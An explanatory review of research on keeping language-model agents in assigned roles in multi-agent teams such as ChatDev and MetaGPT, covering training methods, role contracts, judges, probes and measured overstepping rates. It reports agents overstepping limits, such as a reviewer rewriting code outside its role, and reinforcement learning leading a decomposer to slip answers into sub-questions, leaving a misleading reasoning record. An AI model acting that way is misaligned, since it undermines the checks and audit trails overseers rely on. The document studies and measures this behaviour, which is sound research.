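# Training language models to hold assigned roles in multi-agent systems

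## Roles in agent teams and the ways of training them

A multi-agent system built from language models is a group of models that work on one task together, each under its own instructions. Designers usually give each model a different job, such as planning, writing or checking. The models sometimes do each other's jobs, and training can make this more or less common.

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an answer in which a code reviewer oversteps its role in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a small software company. The reviewer ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its instructions allowed it only to give high-priority comments and suggest revisions. The program should have shown users facts about cultures but only printed a greeting. The reviewer pointed this out and listed what was missing, then wrote the program itself, introducing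 it with "Here is an updated version of the code".

Writing code is the Programmer's job in ChatDev, and the reviewer's code leaves the conversation with a second version of the program that nobody has reviewed. Although this can look harmless or even helpful, Yang and colleagues warn of duplicated work, conflicts over who is responsible for what, and contamination of the context that later agents read. With the same model, they found at least one such lapse in about 43% of ChatDev tasks.

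### Agents, role prompts and team configurations

*Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a triple, $A_i = (L_i, R_i, B_i)$, where $L_i$ is the language model with its settings, $R_i$ is a description of the role in ordinary language, and $B_i$ is the behaviour trajectory, meaning what the agent produces while the team works. Two agents can share the same $L$ and differ only in $R$. The ChatDev experiments usually start this way, with a single model filling every role, so the CEO and the Programmer have the same weights but are given different text.

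A role is the set of duties and limits that the designer assigns to one agent, and the role prompt is the instruction text that states them. Role fidelity is the degree to which the agent's behaviour matches its role. One way to lose fidelity is role overstepping, which means doing work that the role descriptions assign to another agent. An agent that does its own job badly has not overstepped. A reviewer that suggests what the Programmer should do next has not overstepped either, at least under the rules that Yang and colleagues use for judging transcripts, because it has not done the Programmer's work.

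So nobody can identify overstepping from the act alone. *CodeAgent* (2024) describes another team of agents for code review, and its reviewer's role prompt includes "fixing bugs", so a reviewer that repairs code there is doing its job. Role prompts can also be so loose that it is hard to tell whether an agent has overstepped. ChatDev's CEO prompt, which *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints, lists the role's responsibilities as decision-maker, "leader, manager, and executor", and "executor" could cover nearly anything.

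A team's configuration covers which roles are present, which models fill them, and in what order and over what channels they communicate. A result from one configuration may not hold in another. For example, a reviewer that stays in role when it talks only to a programmer may behave differently once a tester joins or a weaker model takes over the programming.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT

Much of the evidence on overstepping comes from two frameworks for writing software, so their workings matter.

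*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns pairs of agents to each stage of the waterfall model of software development, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. Its "chat chain" divides design, coding and testing into subtasks such as code writing or code review. In each subtask, an instructor agent says what to do and an assistant agent answers with a solution. They stop after two code modifications that change nothing, or after ten rounds. The agreed solution passes to the next phase without the conversation that led to it. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven available roles: CEO, CPO (chief product officer), CTO (chief technology officer), Programmer, Reviewer, Designer and Tester. An agent's role may change from phase to phase.

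Qian and colleagues name "role flipping" as one of the obstacles to long exchanges between agents, along with repeated instructions and fake replies. To prevent role flipping, they wrote matching system prompts for both sides of each pair. ChatDev also reverses roles on purpose. Before answering, the assistant may question the instructor, for example about the exact name of a software library, which reduces invented or incomplete code. Anyone measuring role fidelity in ChatDev has to allow this reversal while still detecting when a reviewer writes the program.

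*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) coordinates its agents through documents instead of the conversation used in ChatDev. Its five roles are Product Manager, Architect, Project Manager, Engineer and QA Engineer. Each has a profile with a name, a goal and constraints, and some have tools for their work, such as web search for the Product Manager and code execution for the Engineer. The order of work follows a standard operating procedure borrowed from human software firms. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, which the Architect turns into file lists, data structures and interface definitions. The Project Manager then assigns tasks, the Engineer writes and debugs code, and the QA Engineer writes tests. Each role has a fixed output format. The documents go into a shared pool, where each agent subscribes to the kinds that concern its role and acts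 only once all the documents it depends on have arrived.

These formats make it harder for agents to overstep their roles but don't prevent it. An Architect that must deliver an interface definition has less opportunity to take over another agent's job through conversation, but it can still fill the fields with work that belongs to the Engineer.

The two papers disagree on whether MetaGPT or ChatDev writes better software. Hong and colleagues report that MetaGPT scored higher on executability across seven tasks, 3.75 against 2.25 on a four-point scale. Qian and colleagues ran both frameworks on ChatGPT-3.5 and report that ChatDev scored higher on their own composite measure of quality, 0.3953 against 0.1523. The tasks and measures differ, and neither comparison examined whether agents kept their roles.

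### What the division of labour is for

Designers who split work among several agents instead of giving it all to one capable model usually hope for independent checking, parallel work, cheaper executors, or an auditable record.

Checking is the most familiar reason for giving agents separate roles. A reviewer who did not write the code may see what its author missed, and MetaGPT has agents produce intermediate documents partly so that they can verify each other's results. The check is less independent if both roles use the same weights, because the writer and reviewer probably share many blind spots. If the reviewer rewrites the code, even that limited check is lost, because the new code has no separate reviewer.

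Parallel work needs tasks that several agents can do at once. ChatDev and MetaGPT, as their designers describe them, run in sequence, so experiments on them provide little evidence about the benefit of working in parallel. Commercial systems rely on parallel work much more. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys these systems and cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system. Zhang treats these figures as company reports that nobody has independently reproduced. They still show that deployed teams have grown far beyond the two to seven roles in the role experiments.

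*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) presents a two-model pipeline for multi-step questions that illustrates both cheaper executors and auditability. A 7-billion-parameter decomposer splits the question into sub-questions, and a half-billion-parameter solver answers them in order. If the decomposer keeps to its role, most of the answering can go to the small model, several solvers could share it, and a reader can follow each step. If the decomposer includes the answer in a sub-question, the solver merely copies it out. The final answer may well be right, but the large model has done the small model's work and the record of the reasoning is misleading.

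There is some direct evidence that roles help. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from all of ChatDev's system prompts, quality fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop of any change they tried. Programmers without a role that favoured graphical interfaces defaulted to command-line programs, and reviewers without a "careful reviewer" role gave vaguer feedback. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two tasks, adding roles one at a time. An Engineer alone scored 1.0 out of 4 for executability and cost $0.915, while a team of four scored 4.0 and cost $1.385.

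Neither test isolates role-keeping. The ChatDev test shows that role prompts change what the agents produce, but the agents could still be overstepping their roles all the time. In MetaGPT, each new role also added a document and another pass over the problem, so one well-prompted agent writing the same documents in turn might do as well.

### How training changes an agent

A role prompt leaves the model's weights alone. Training changes them, and the role experiments use two main kinds.

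Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of the output it should produce. Each example pairs an input $x$ (the role prompt and the conversation so far) with a target text $y$, and training adjusts the weights $\phi$ to make the target more probable, token by token. A token is a word or piece of a word. Zhou and colleagues write the loss over $m$ examples in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\phi\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

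For role training, the model is trained to imitate transcripts in which the agent stayed in role. It can learn only what the transcripts contain, and it gets no explicit signal about behaviour to avoid.

Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory and computation, so most of these experiments train an adapter with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $\phi_0$ and trains a correction to it, giving $\phi = \phi_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, is small. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it requires training only 128,000, less than one percent as many. Zhou and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all use rank 16. Because adapters are small, a team can use a different one for each role with a single base model.

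Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model, which this literature calls the policy $\pi_\theta$, produces an answer, a scoring rule gives it a reward $R$, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(R(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. Answers that beat the baseline become more probable and answers below it less so. Since the model generates its own attempts, it can find strategies that no transcript contained. This is the attraction of the method, and also the danger, because a strategy that earns reward by leaving the role counts as a success unless the reward includes the role.

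A common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. This keeps the model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. It is a blunt instrument for roles. The penalty depends on how much the model's output has changed, whether the agent has become better at its job or has stopped doing it. Cao and colleagues make a related point: penalties of this type do not specifically preserve the difference that the role prompt makes to the model's predictions.

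Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way to choose the baseline. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same input, and each attempt gets an advantage that compares its reward with those of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failures. If all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Cao and colleagues use a similar method, REINFORCE with a group baseline.

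An "attempt" is clearly defined for a single model but not for a team. If the attempt is the whole team's run and the reward depends only on the final answer, every agent receives the same reward, even a reviewer that wrote the code instead of reviewing it.

### Two aims that call for different training

"Training a model to hold its role" can mean training one set of weights for a single role, or teaching a model to keep whatever role its prompt assigns. Success at one does not imply success at the other.

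The fine-tuning experiments on ChatDev train models for fixed roles. Zhou and colleagues trained the CEO and the CPO, the two agents they found responsible for most of the overstepping, each on its own transcripts. As a comparison for their own method, Yang and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each troublesome role on 800 transcripts. An adapter trained only on CEO transcripts may play the CEO very dependably, but it has not been trained to switch roles when the prompt changes. Context distillation goes furthest in fixing a role, because it trains the effect of a prompt into the weights and the designer then discards the prompt.

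This may be enough for a team whose roles never change. But a team that later adds a security auditor, or whose reviewer is only sometimes allowed to fix bugs, needs a model that follows the role prompt. The natural test is to change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Training such a model presumably requires many different roles, including cases where the same act is right under one prompt and wrong under another.

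Cao and colleagues penalise changes during training to how a role prompt shifts a model's predictions relative to a neutral prompt, so that the role prompt keeps its effect. But each of their trained modules has its own adapter and a single role. The method preserves the model's existing response to one role prompt rather than teaching it to obey new ones.

These aims only partly match the two ways of storing the weights. Separate policies use distinct weights or adapters for each role, while a shared policy uses one trained set for all roles. A shared policy trained on a planner, a critic and an executor has to tell those three prompts apart, but it may have learned only a fixed behavior for each and be unable to follow a prompt for a fourth role.

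### Two meanings of "role drift"

The literature uses "role drift" and its near-synonyms for two different things, and mixing them up leads to the wrong remedy.

Drift over a conversation is a loss of role fidelity as turns accumulate, with no change in the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues write that role limits set by prompts weaken over long interactions, but they don't measure this. Their overstepping rate counts a test case if the agent crosses a boundary at any point in ten turns, so it cannot be used to tell whether agents overstep more in later turns. Cao and colleagues cite work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which models in role-playing dialogue came to contradict their assigned personas over successive turns.

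In drift during training, weight updates reduce an agent's role fidelity, often while the team's accuracy rises. Cao and colleagues use "drift" in this sense. After ten rounds of reinforcement learning, their decomposer put answers into its sub-questions far more often than before, and this increase was not due to a longer conversation.

To measure drift over a conversation, one compares the same model's early turns with its late ones, while measuring drift during training means giving the same inputs to versions of the model saved at different points in the run. Restarting the conversation or repeating the role prompt may well correct an agent that has drifted from its role after forty turns, but if training has changed the weights, the drift will appear from the first turn of every new conversation.

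## Stating a role so that departures from it can be measured

Measuring role fidelity requires a role description precise enough for two people to agree on whether an agent departed from the role, and a way to check the agent's output against that description. Many role prompts, including the one for ChatDev's CEO, are too vague for this.

### Writing a role as a contract

Software engineers have long specified what a component must and must not do, a practice known as design by contract. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) applies this practice to agents. Its system, Agent Trajectory Control, checks each message before the rest of the team sees it. Each role has required behaviours, prohibited behaviours and permitted speech acts, such as asserting, questioning, verifying or delegating. For instance, a retriever may report what a document contains but may not conclude from it that a request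 has been approved.

It also helps to write down what information the role may see and when it must hand over to another agent. A contract with all four entries, for a three-agent team that writes software, might look like this:

| | Planner | Critic | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | Divide the request into steps, each with a test of completion | Compare the program with the request, list each fault and its location, then accept or return the work | Carry out every step and report the changes and test results |
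| Must not | Write code for the program, or judge finished work | Edit the program, post a new version of it, or change the plan | Add, drop or reorder steps, or accept its own work |
| May see | The request and the list of files | The request, the plan, the test results and a read-only copy of the program | The plan and the program, but not the request |
| Hands over | When every step has a test | When it has accepted or returned the work | When every step is done or one is blocked |

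Each entry refers to something an observer can look for in a transcript or log, so "review carefully" would not qualify. The required acts matter as much as the forbidden ones, because an agent that does nothing never oversteps. An agent can also break the contract without overstepping, for example when an executor leaves out its test results.

The "may see" row follows *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which enforces such limits with operating-system permissions. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit or run anything, the executor works from a short brief, and the verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence before giving a verdict. No single agent can do all three of reading the requirements, changing the program and approving the result. Permissions prevent some breaches, and the system can still log the attempts.

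Prompts and permissions both leave borderline cases. Suppose the critic sees that a loop stops one item early. Pointing this out is ordinary criticism, and posting a corrected file is overstepping. A comment such as "on line 14, change < to <=" falls between the two. The contract above allows it, since the executor still has to make the change and the critic still has to look at the result. A stricter designer might ban all replacement code, reasoning that twenty one-line fixes amount to a rewrite. Either rule is workable, but the designer has to choose one before anyone starts counting violations, because the choice could change the overstepping rate considerably.

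A step that names a nonexistent file is a hard case for the executor. It may be able to guess the intended file, but under this contract it should report the step as blocked, which takes another round of messages. A designer who finds that too slow can permit small substitutions as long as the executor reports them. The planner's work naturally stops at specifying a function's name and inputs, and the executor writes the body.

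Sometimes a breach of role differs from acceptable behaviour only in its wording. Maliha and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the team's memory and writes, "The user should choose option B because it is cheaper." In their corrected version, the agent writes that option B has the lowest cost among the available choices. Both versions give the next agent the same reason to pick option B, but only the first is a recommendation.

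A designer can also include a borderline case in the prompt. Cao and colleagues tell their decomposer to refer to earlier answers by number, and give a good example, "What is the population of #1?", and a bad one, "What is the population of Nepal?" This turns the vague duty of splitting a question without solving it into a rule that a short program can check.

### Checking for a marker or a format

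The simplest measure is whether a required piece of formatting appears. In ChatDev, a termination marker, the word INFO in angle brackets, shows that an agent has stated its decision in the correct form. Zhou and colleagues use this marker to select training transcripts in which the CEO and CPO kept their roles. They also calculate overstepping rates under a strict criterion, which requires the angle brackets, and a relaxed one, which accepts the bare word.

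For one untrained team running on Qwen2.5-7B, the overstepping rate is 46.4% under the strict reading and 67.0% under the relaxed one. The agents' behaviour is the same, so the difference of more than 20 points comes from a rule about punctuation. The rate also rises under the relaxed reading, which is odd, because accepting more forms of the marker should lower the rate if the marker is a sign that an agent kept its role. For Llama-3.1-8B the two readings differ by only about one point, which suggests that the size of the problem depends on how each model formats its output.

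A marker is at best indirect evidence that an agent kept to its role. A CEO agent passes the check if it designs the whole product and then prints the marker, and it may fail if it makes a proper decision but forgets the marker. The check still helps catch agents that never finish their turn correctly, and it takes almost no compute to run.

Rules that inspect only the results of an agent's work can miss steps that the agent skipped. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) varies users' behaviour to test whether models keep to their role specifications. For a web agent, it compares a language model's judgements with a rule-based check of the application's saved state. The two agree poorly (κ = 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the breaches that the language model found were steps that the user had requested and the agent had skipped, and a skipped step often leaves no trace in the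 saved state. A check on the contract's required acts therefore needs to cover the user's request as well as the result.

### Asking a model to judge the transcript

A language model can judge from a transcript whether an agent did work assigned to another role, however the agent phrased it. Yang and colleagues give GPT-4o all the role definitions, the current agent's role and that agent's output, and have it label the output role-adherent or role-overstepping. They instruct it to allow suggestions, to ignore whether the output is correct or complete, and not to base the label on isolated words such as "code" or "test".

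In their appendix, Yang and colleagues compare the GPT-4o judge's labels with their own manual labels for three ChatDev roles running on Qwen2.5-7B. They drew 100 trajectories, apparently for each role, half of which GPT-4o had labelled as adherent and half as overstepping. They labelled these trajectories without seeing its labels. Agreement was 100% for the CEO, 98% for the CPO and 96% for the Code Reviewer.

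This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the authors' rule much as they would, but weaker evidence about how many lapses it misses, because the sample contains equal numbers of the judge's two labels and real transcripts don't. If all four disagreements about the reviewer were lapses that GPT-4o had labelled as adherent, then 4 of its 50 adherent labels, or 8%, were wrong. Among 1,000 new trajectories, GPT-4o might label 100 as overstepping and 900 as adherent. At the same 8% error rate, 72 of those 900 would be missed lapses, and the judge would have found only 100 of 172. If the four errors went the other way, the reported agreement would still be 96%, but GPT-4o would have missed roughly no lapses and wrongly labelled about eight agents as overstepping.

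Borderline cases are also harder to judge than clear ones. In *RoleFUZZER*, a GPT-5-mini judge and human annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on clear breaches by the web agent, but 78.7% of the time on whether there was any deviation. Humans agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with the judge. When people disagree this much about small deviations, the specification probably needs more work, because improving the judge won't add a missing rule.

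Researchers then have to turn the labels into a rate, and the result depends on the unit they choose. The overstepping rate counts a task if it contains even one lapse, so longer conversations give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent oversteps in 5% of its turns, independently each time, the probability of at least one lapse is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, in a ten-turn task and 64% in a twenty-turn task, even though the agent is no worse in the longer one. Yang and colleagues report the number of overstepping trajectories alongside the rate, which helps. Dividing that number by the total number of trajectories would help more when teams differ in size or conversations differ in length.

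### Comparing behaviour with role descriptions

Zhou and colleagues wanted a continuous quantity that training could improve directly, rather than labels from judges. Their role clarity score measures whether each agent's output resembles its own role description more than the other agents' role descriptions.

The calculation starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model processes agent $i$'s behaviour and the description of role $j$, and averaging its final-layer states over the tokens gives vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$. Their cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1:

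$$s_{ij} = \cos(\mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

A softmax then turns each agent's row of similarities into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of roles and $\tau$ is a temperature: the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. If every agent resembled only its own role, the matrix $P$ of these shares would be the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues subtract the identity to get the deviation $M = P - I$. They measure its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, and convert that into a score:

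$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert M \rVert_F}$$

A perfect match gives a norm of 0 and a score of 1.

Take two agents, each with a similarity of 0.8 to its own role and 0.6 to the other's. At a temperature of 0.1, the own-role share is $e^{8}/(e^{8}+e^{6})$, or about 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for the other role. The deviation matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.12 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & -0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its norm is about 0.24, so $C \approx 0.81$. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give shares of 0.55 and 0.45, a norm of 0.90 and a score of 0.53. The agents and their texts are the same in both calculations, so a clarity score means little without its temperature. At a temperature of 1, even similarities of 1 and −1, the most extreme possible cosines, give a score of only 0.81. Zhou and colleagues report scores of about 0.91 after tuning, so they must have used a lower temperature.

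If the embeddings don't discriminate between two roles at all, every share is 0.5. The four entries of $M$ are then 0.5 or −0.5, so the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5. With two roles, the score falls below 0.5 only when agents resemble each other's roles more than their own. For $n$ roles, the no-discrimination score is $1/(1+\sqrt{n-1})$, which is 0.41 for three roles and 0.33 for five. Scores from teams of different sizes are not comparable without adjusting for this.

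Another difficulty is that in teams with three or more roles, an agent can add less to the norm, and so score better, despite resembling its own role less. Zhou and colleagues argue that the norm always falls as agents become more like their own roles, but their proof covers only an upper bound on the norm. Suppose an agent has a share of 0.60 for its own role and almost all of the remaining 0.40 for one other role. Its row adds 0.32 to the squared norm. An agent with a share of 0.55 for its own role, and the rest divided equally between two other roles, adds only 0.30.

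The more basic weakness is that embeddings capture subject matter at least as much as what an agent does. A critic that explains a faulty loop and a critic that rewrites it both produce text about loops. If the critic's role description is also full of words about code, the rewrite could look perfectly in role.

The score can also rise without any change in behaviour. During training, Zhou and colleagues encode the role descriptions with the original weights but the agents' output with the updated ones. Training can therefore raise the score by changing how the model represents a text, as well as by changing which texts it writes. Overstepping can also fall sharply while the clarity score hardly moves, as happened when they left the clarity term out of the training loss.

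Yang and colleagues also report a "Role Clarity Score", but theirs is the cosine similarity between an agent's output and its own role prompt, with no comparison to other roles and no softmax. An agent whose output resembles every role prompt in the team would score well. Their score of 0.62 for an untrained ChatDev team and Zhou's 0.53 for a similar one are on different scales.

### Probes

A probe tests whether an agent fulfills a particular duty, either by changing the agent's input or by checking its output for a specific act. Cao and colleagues use one probe of each kind.

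The evidence-swap probe applies to a question-answering pipeline in which a retriever fetches Wikipedia passages and a Reader, running on Qwen2.5-3B, answers yes or no. The Reader's role is to answer from the passages rather than from memory. The probe tests this by changing a passage so that it supports the opposite answer.

One question is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered version places Mount Diablo in Nevada. A Reader that keeps its role now answers no, which is false about the real mountains but correct under its instructions, while one that relies on memory still answers yes. The Reader's evidence-following accuracy is the share of altered questions on which it follows the passage.

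Cao and colleagues give 0.506 as the chance floor for a Reader that ignores the passages, but a Reader that ignored them and remembered every fact correctly would score zero, because each swap makes the remembered answer wrong. A score near 0.5 could come from guessing, from always answering yes, or from following the passage about half the time. Pairing each altered question with its original helps separate these cases, since a Reader that always says yes never changes its answer.

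The answer-insertion probe measures the fraction of the decomposer's sub-questions that contain an answer entity the solver was supposed to find. For example, one question in the dataset asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer's first sub-question is where Imperial, Texas is, which is acceptable. Its next two sub-questions mention "Pecos County, Texas", although it should have written "#1" and left the solver to find the county.

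The probe needs a list of correct answers, so it works on a benchmark but not on most live traffic. It also checks only for names, so a decomposer could give the answer away undetected by describing Pecos County without naming it.

Cao and colleagues check that the role prompt affects the results of probes like these before relying on them. The untrained decomposer inserted answers into 13% of sub-questions under its role prompt and 21% under a neutral prompt without the ban on answer entities. The untrained Reader's evidence-following accuracy was 0.66 with the role prompt and 0.58 without it. Both differences are small but in the expected direction. If there had been no difference, either the prompt was ineffective or the probe was testing something else.

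Some plausible probes don't separate good behaviour from bad. Cao and colleagues also removed all the passages from the decomposer's input, and accuracy collapsed both for a decomposer that inserted answers and for one that kept its role, because both needed the passages, though for different purposes.

Each probe also covers only the duty it was built for, so a good result on one doesn't show that an agent performs its whole role well. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tests agents that turn subordinates' reports into a final decision, in settings modelled on peer review, appeal courts and parliamentary inquiries. It changes the subordinates' material in controlled ways and records how the senior agent's output changes. Across eight models, senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of rulings. But they followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions,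 and they omitted witnesses' stated limitations from up to 65% of the claims they cited.

### Combining measures into role-drift energy

Maliha and colleagues give each message a score, called role-drift energy, that combines several kinds of evidence. They use "role drift" for any single message that breaks the contract, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an agent has changed over a conversation or during training.

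A fixed encoder turns the message into a vector $z$. Role descriptions and examples of good behaviour define a region of the vector space for each role, called its subspace. $P$ is the projection onto the agent's own subspace and $Q$ the projection onto the combined subspaces of all the other roles. The energy is then

$$E = \alpha\lVert (I-P)z \rVert^2 + \beta\lVert Qz \rVert^2 + \gamma D_{\text{ling}} + \delta D_{\text{logic}}$$

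The term with $\alpha$ measures how much of the message lies outside the agent's own role, and the term with $\beta$ measures how much lies inside other agents' roles. $D_{\text{ling}}$ adds up a classifier's confidence that the message contains speech acts the role doesn't allow. $D_{\text{logic}}$ counts the contract's prohibited behaviours that occur and its required behaviours that are missing.

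Maliha and colleagues chose the weights 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75 only by tuning them on validation data. The weighted terms include a squared distance, a sum of confidences and a count, which have no natural common scale. A message that scores 0.5 outside its role and 0.4 inside other roles but breaks no rule has an energy of 0.90. One that scores 0.1 on each of these terms but breaks one rule has an energy of 0.95. If $\delta$, the weight on broken rules, were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the second energy would drop to 0.70, and the message that broke a rule would appear safer.

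Maliha and colleagues used a fixed rubric to label messages in a pilot sample as stable or drifted, and found a mean energy of 0.36 for the stable messages and 1.47 for the drifted ones. All four terms were higher for the drifted messages, so any positive weights would have given those messages the higher mean. The choice of weights becomes a problem when one ranks individual messages or regenerates every message above a threshold.

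The separate terms are more informative than their sum. $D_{\text{logic}}$ counts the rule violations found by the automatic check against the explicit contract. It averaged 0.31 among the messages that the rubric marked as drifted, so at least 69% of those messages passed the check. Either the contracts were incomplete or the software missed many behaviours when extracting them from text.

The two geometric terms also overlap, with a correlation of 0.76 in the pilot. Maliha and colleagues interpret this as agents moving towards other roles as well as away from their own. Some of the correlation follows from the definitions, because any part of a message that lies outside the agent's own subspace and inside another's counts in both terms. Roles can also legitimately share directions. For example, a planner and a critic both reason and cite evidence, so even a faithful message may have some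 leakage.

### Why task accuracy cannot stand in for these measures

These measures take effort, but the task score that most teams already have can't reliably replace them, because its relation to overstepping varies between teams. A decomposer that inserts answers can raise the team's accuracy, but in Yang and colleagues' ChatDev runs on Qwen2.5-7B, tasks with overstepping had quality scores about 21% lower than tasks without it. Overstepping may not have caused that difference, since difficult tasks could have led to both the overstepping and the poor programs. A task score can also be low when every agent stays in role, for example because the critic missed a bug.

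Kim and colleagues tested the relation more directly by running the same 25 tasks with roles set only by prompts and with roles enforced by separate permissions and message histories. Across 400 valid runs with three model families, including a condition with shared history, they found no significant difference in pass rates after correcting for multiple comparisons, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest one. Enforcement did change how the agents behaved. The verifier's attempts to edit code fell from 256 to 72, while the executor's instances of planning work rose from 261 to 416, perhaps because an executor that sees only a brief has to work out the missing steps itself.

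## How often untrained agents leave their roles, and whether long conversations make it worse

Published figures for how often untrained agents leave their roles range from 0.5% to 81%, partly because they measure different things. The lowest figures are percentages of all the failures annotators found, while the highest are percentages of tasks in which an agent left its role. Even when two studies both count tasks, their rates for the same model on the same benchmark differ by a factor of two. The evidence that longer conversations make agents more likely to leave their roles is even more limited.

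### Breaches of role as a share of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts from teams of agents running on GPT-4o and Claude-3 in frameworks that included ChatDev and MetaGPT. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). One type, "disobey role specification", applies when an agent ignores the duties or limits of its role, and it may end up behaving like another agent.

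MAST's reported rate for this failure changed between revisions. It was 1.57% in March 2025 (151 traces), 0.50% in April (just over 200 traces) and 1.5% in October (1,642 traces). *Maat* (2026), which maps its own safeguards onto MAST, leaves out the frequencies because of these changes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists 1.5% and attributes it to its own trajectories, but its rates match MAST's October figures, so they are probably not a second measurement.

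The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of failures and don't directly measure the share of tasks affected. The early figures also rest on small counts of role breaches. The March percentages fit 6 breaches among 382 failures, and the April percentages fit 3 among 601, so a handful of labels could account for the whole change. Even if each of the six March breaches came from a different trace, they would affect only 4% of the 151 traces.

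By MAST's count, disobeying a role specification is one of the rarer ways for a team to fail. Zhou and colleagues cite MAST when they call it "a major failure mode", but MAST's numbers don't support that description.

MAST could be missing a good deal of overstepping, though. Its annotators were looking for reasons why teams did not reach their goals, so they may not have recorded a reviewer who rewrote a program and got it right. People labelled only some of the traces, and Cemri and colleagues relied on OpenAI's o1 model for the rest. In a small test set, o1 found 77% of the failures that human annotators had marked, but that figure covers all 14 kinds together, and the rate for a rare kind could be quite different. A reviewer's unrequested rewrite could also be easy to miss because it might take up only twenty lines, while the traces average more than 15,000.

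### Overstepping rates in ChatDev and MetaGPT

The rates for small open models are far higher. Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev on the 500 test tasks of SWE-Dev, a benchmark in which the team adds features to existing code. By the strict version of the termination marker, the CEO or CPO overstepped at least once in ten turns in 46.4% of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and in 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. With 500 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference between the models could be chance. Overstepping wasn't consistently more common on harder tasks. Qwen overstepped more on the hard half of the benchmark (49.7% against 43.0%), and Llama on the easy half (45.2% against 41.6%).

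Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and broke the rate down by role, on 2,000 other SWE-Dev tasks with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Framework | Role | Tasks in which the role overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | CEO | 35.7% |
| ChatDev | CPO | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code Reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 1.4% |
| ChatDev | CTO | 1.2% |
| ChatDev | Software Test Engineer | 0.7% |
| MetaGPT | Product Manager | 19.2% |
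| MetaGPT | Project Manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | QA Engineer | 2.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 0.6% |

Nearly all the overstepping comes from roles that decide, manage or comment, and hardly any from roles that write code or tests. This may be because a model asked about software tends to write it, which breaks a CEO's role but not a Programmer's. But the CTO and the Architect almost never write someone else's code, despite having plenty of chances to, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation. How each prompt is worded and when each agent enters the conversation probably matter too.

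MetaGPT's agents overstep their roles less often than ChatDev's, which fits the idea that fixed document formats leave less room for overstepping. Even with those formats, the Product Manager overstepped in about one task in five.

### Two rates for the same model and benchmark

SRDD is a collection of 1,200 short software requests that came with ChatDev. For ChatDev running on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou and colleagues report overstepping in 81.3% of SRDD tasks, and Yang and colleagues report 42.7%.

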